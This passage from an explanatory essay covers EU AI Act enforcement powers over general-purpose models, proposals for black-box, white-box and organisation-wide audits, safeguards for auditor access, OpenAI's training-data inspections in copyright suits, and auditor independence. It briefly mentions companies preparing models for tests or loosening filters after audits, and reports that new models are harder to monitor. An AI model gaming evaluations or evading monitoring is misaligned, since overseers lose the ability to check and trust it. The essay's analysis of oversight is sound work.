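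The Commission can make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its model for the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, had argued in April for writing deep access into the regulation, so that the Commission could detect the risks the AI Act is meant to address.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million.

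So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

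*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes those questions and an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results.

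The Commission will need staff as well as legal powers to examine models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is too few to study dozens of companies' models in depth, so the Commission will have to choose a few to examine or rely on outside experts.

The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026. The AI Office now directly supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI in very large platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This should help with faults caused by the filters and instructions around a model. The procedural rules for these cases were still a draft in October, and adoption was planned by the end of the year.

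The same amendments also delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so the woman the bank refused must wait for those rules, though she can still use her existing right to an explanation.

### How deep an audit should go

Private auditors usually get whatever access the company agrees to, and researchers disagree about how much they need.

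Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because it lets them test the model people will face. They also don't have to see any proprietary code or data, can use the same test on every company, and can repeat it after a company retrains its model. To decide when an auditor needs more access, Cen and Alur suggest treating the audit as a statistical test of a claim.

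Suppose the bank says it wrongly refuses no more than 4% of good borrowers. An auditor runs its network on 200 past applications from people who repaid their loans. If the true rate is exactly 4%, she will find 14 or more wrong refusals only about 3% of the time. So if the law presumes the bank's claim is true, 14 wrong refusals are good evidence against it. If the law presumes the claim is false, the bank needs 3 or fewer, which would happen about 4% of the time at a true rate of 4%. For any result from 4 to 13, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Testing more applications would make it easier to tell a rate slightly above 4% from one slightly below, but it would not show whether the bank knew about a fault.

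Casper and colleagues object that a black-box test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. If none of the 200 borrowers had a high income and a new job, the bank would pass no matter how it treated such people. An auditor can use the weights to search for failures systematically, and the data and documentation to work out where to look.

The main practical objection to Casper and colleagues is that deeper access costs more, risks a leak, and may not help much. In AuditBench, white-box tools rarely improved the investigating agent's results, although the experiment left out some of the most promising tools. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access and methods they used. This would take very little effort and would let readers distinguish an all-clear based on a few weeks of queries from one based on the weights.

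Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, because an audit of one system can be accurate and still mislead. The company may use a riskier model internally, loosen a filter after the auditor leaves, or protect its stored weights badly even if its public service is secure. Brundage and colleagues don't think publication can solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so they propose confidential audits at four AI Assurance Levels. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

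| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, list of key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records | Safety documents, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
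| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed logs | Any process or decision, internal messages about safety | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records for all infrastructure, hardware inspections | Several independent teams, visits at short notice | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced. At these levels an auditor can find mistakes but will probably miss deliberate fraud. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch fraud, but they depend on methods that are not yet ready, such as proofs of how a developer trained a large model.

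The claim that publication isn't enough is weaker for companies willing to publish almost everything. The mismatch in Olmo 2's documentation, for example, was found without an appointed auditor. For the strongest models, though, Brundage and colleagues are probably right, because publishing the weights would also give them to people who want to break into computers.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different audits in mind. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, and a standard set of queries makes sense when an auditor has many tools to compare. A months-long audit makes more sense for the few companies whose models have already broken into real systems. An auditor could also start with queries and get deeper access only if the results are suspicious, but some deep audits should still be routine or chosen at random, because queries can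 miss faults.

### Access without copies

Companies can give an auditor deep access without letting her take anything away. Casper and colleagues group the safeguards that make this possible into technical, physical and legal ones.

The technical safeguard is a remote tool that provides "de facto white-box" access. The auditor sends a calculation to the developer's computers, which run it on the model and return only the result. An auditor could try to copy the weights piece by piece through the results, so the developer can limit how much the tool returns. At one megabyte a day, copying a 14-gigabyte model would take 38 years.

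The physical safeguard is a secure room, where the auditor reads documents or data on the developer's own machine. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to show anyone.

Neither safeguard works well for small secrets. A limit on output protects the weights and the training text because they are huge, but the mixing proportions for the data might fit on one page, and an auditor can remember that a certain training method failed. Only legal safeguards protect secrets like these, such as confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before an auditor can work for a rival. It is therefore easier to give auditors safe access to the weights than to the research behind them.

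The Commission's regulation deals with this problem in its rules for companies accused of an infringement. The file against a developer may contain secrets that a rival supplied as evidence. The accused company can generally see only redacted versions, but a few named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can see the full text. They can't pass on what they read, and the Commission can make them read it on its premises.

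Companies can also use redaction to hide embarrassing facts. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), another publication of the same regulation, lets the Commission require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe whatever it blacks out. If the company doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not secret.

### How lawyers inspected OpenAI's training data

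In September 2024, for example, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it for copyright infringement in a federal court in California agreed on a protocol for inspecting the company's training data. The authors' representatives would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without an internet connection. They would have to sign confidentiality agreements and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy the data.

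For a separate suit by The New York Times and the Daily News, OpenAI provided two virtual machines (simulated computers running on larger ones). The newspapers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data that month. They also said that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers couldn't use them to show where the newspapers' articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

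Both arrangements let the people suing OpenAI search for their own work without giving rivals the data. But inspectors who work on the inspected company's machines depend on that company to preserve their results. An auditor in this position should insist on her own encrypted storage, or at least a daily backup the company can't change.

This kind of access is also slow and expensive, because somebody has to sue first. A novelist who isn't part of the case can't search for her book. The court can learn whether OpenAI used certain works, but the public learns only what appears in open filings or the judgment.

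### Trusting the auditor

If only an auditor sees the artefacts, everyone else has to trust her. But according to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through private contracts and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also switch to a more lenient one the next year.

Accountants have long faced the same problem. Cen and Alur note that auditors customarily audit one another, and that in some industries a public body oversees them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does in the United States. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that researchers look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the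 companies they audit. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI developers in the previous 12 months.

A second audit would probably reassure the public more than a review by a body that only checks procedures. The developer can publish hashes of everything it showed the first auditor, so a second team can confirm it has the same files before repeating the tests. If each team has a 20% chance of missing a fault and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. The benefit is much smaller if they use the same methods or depend on the same company for their income, because they will then tend to miss the same faults.

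Without an audit, the public would have to trust the company, which usually has a stronger reason to mislead people than an independent auditor does. But relying on the auditor instead assumes that she can publish a bad result. If her contract lets the company veto the report, people will see only favorable audits and will learn very little from even an honest auditor's approval.
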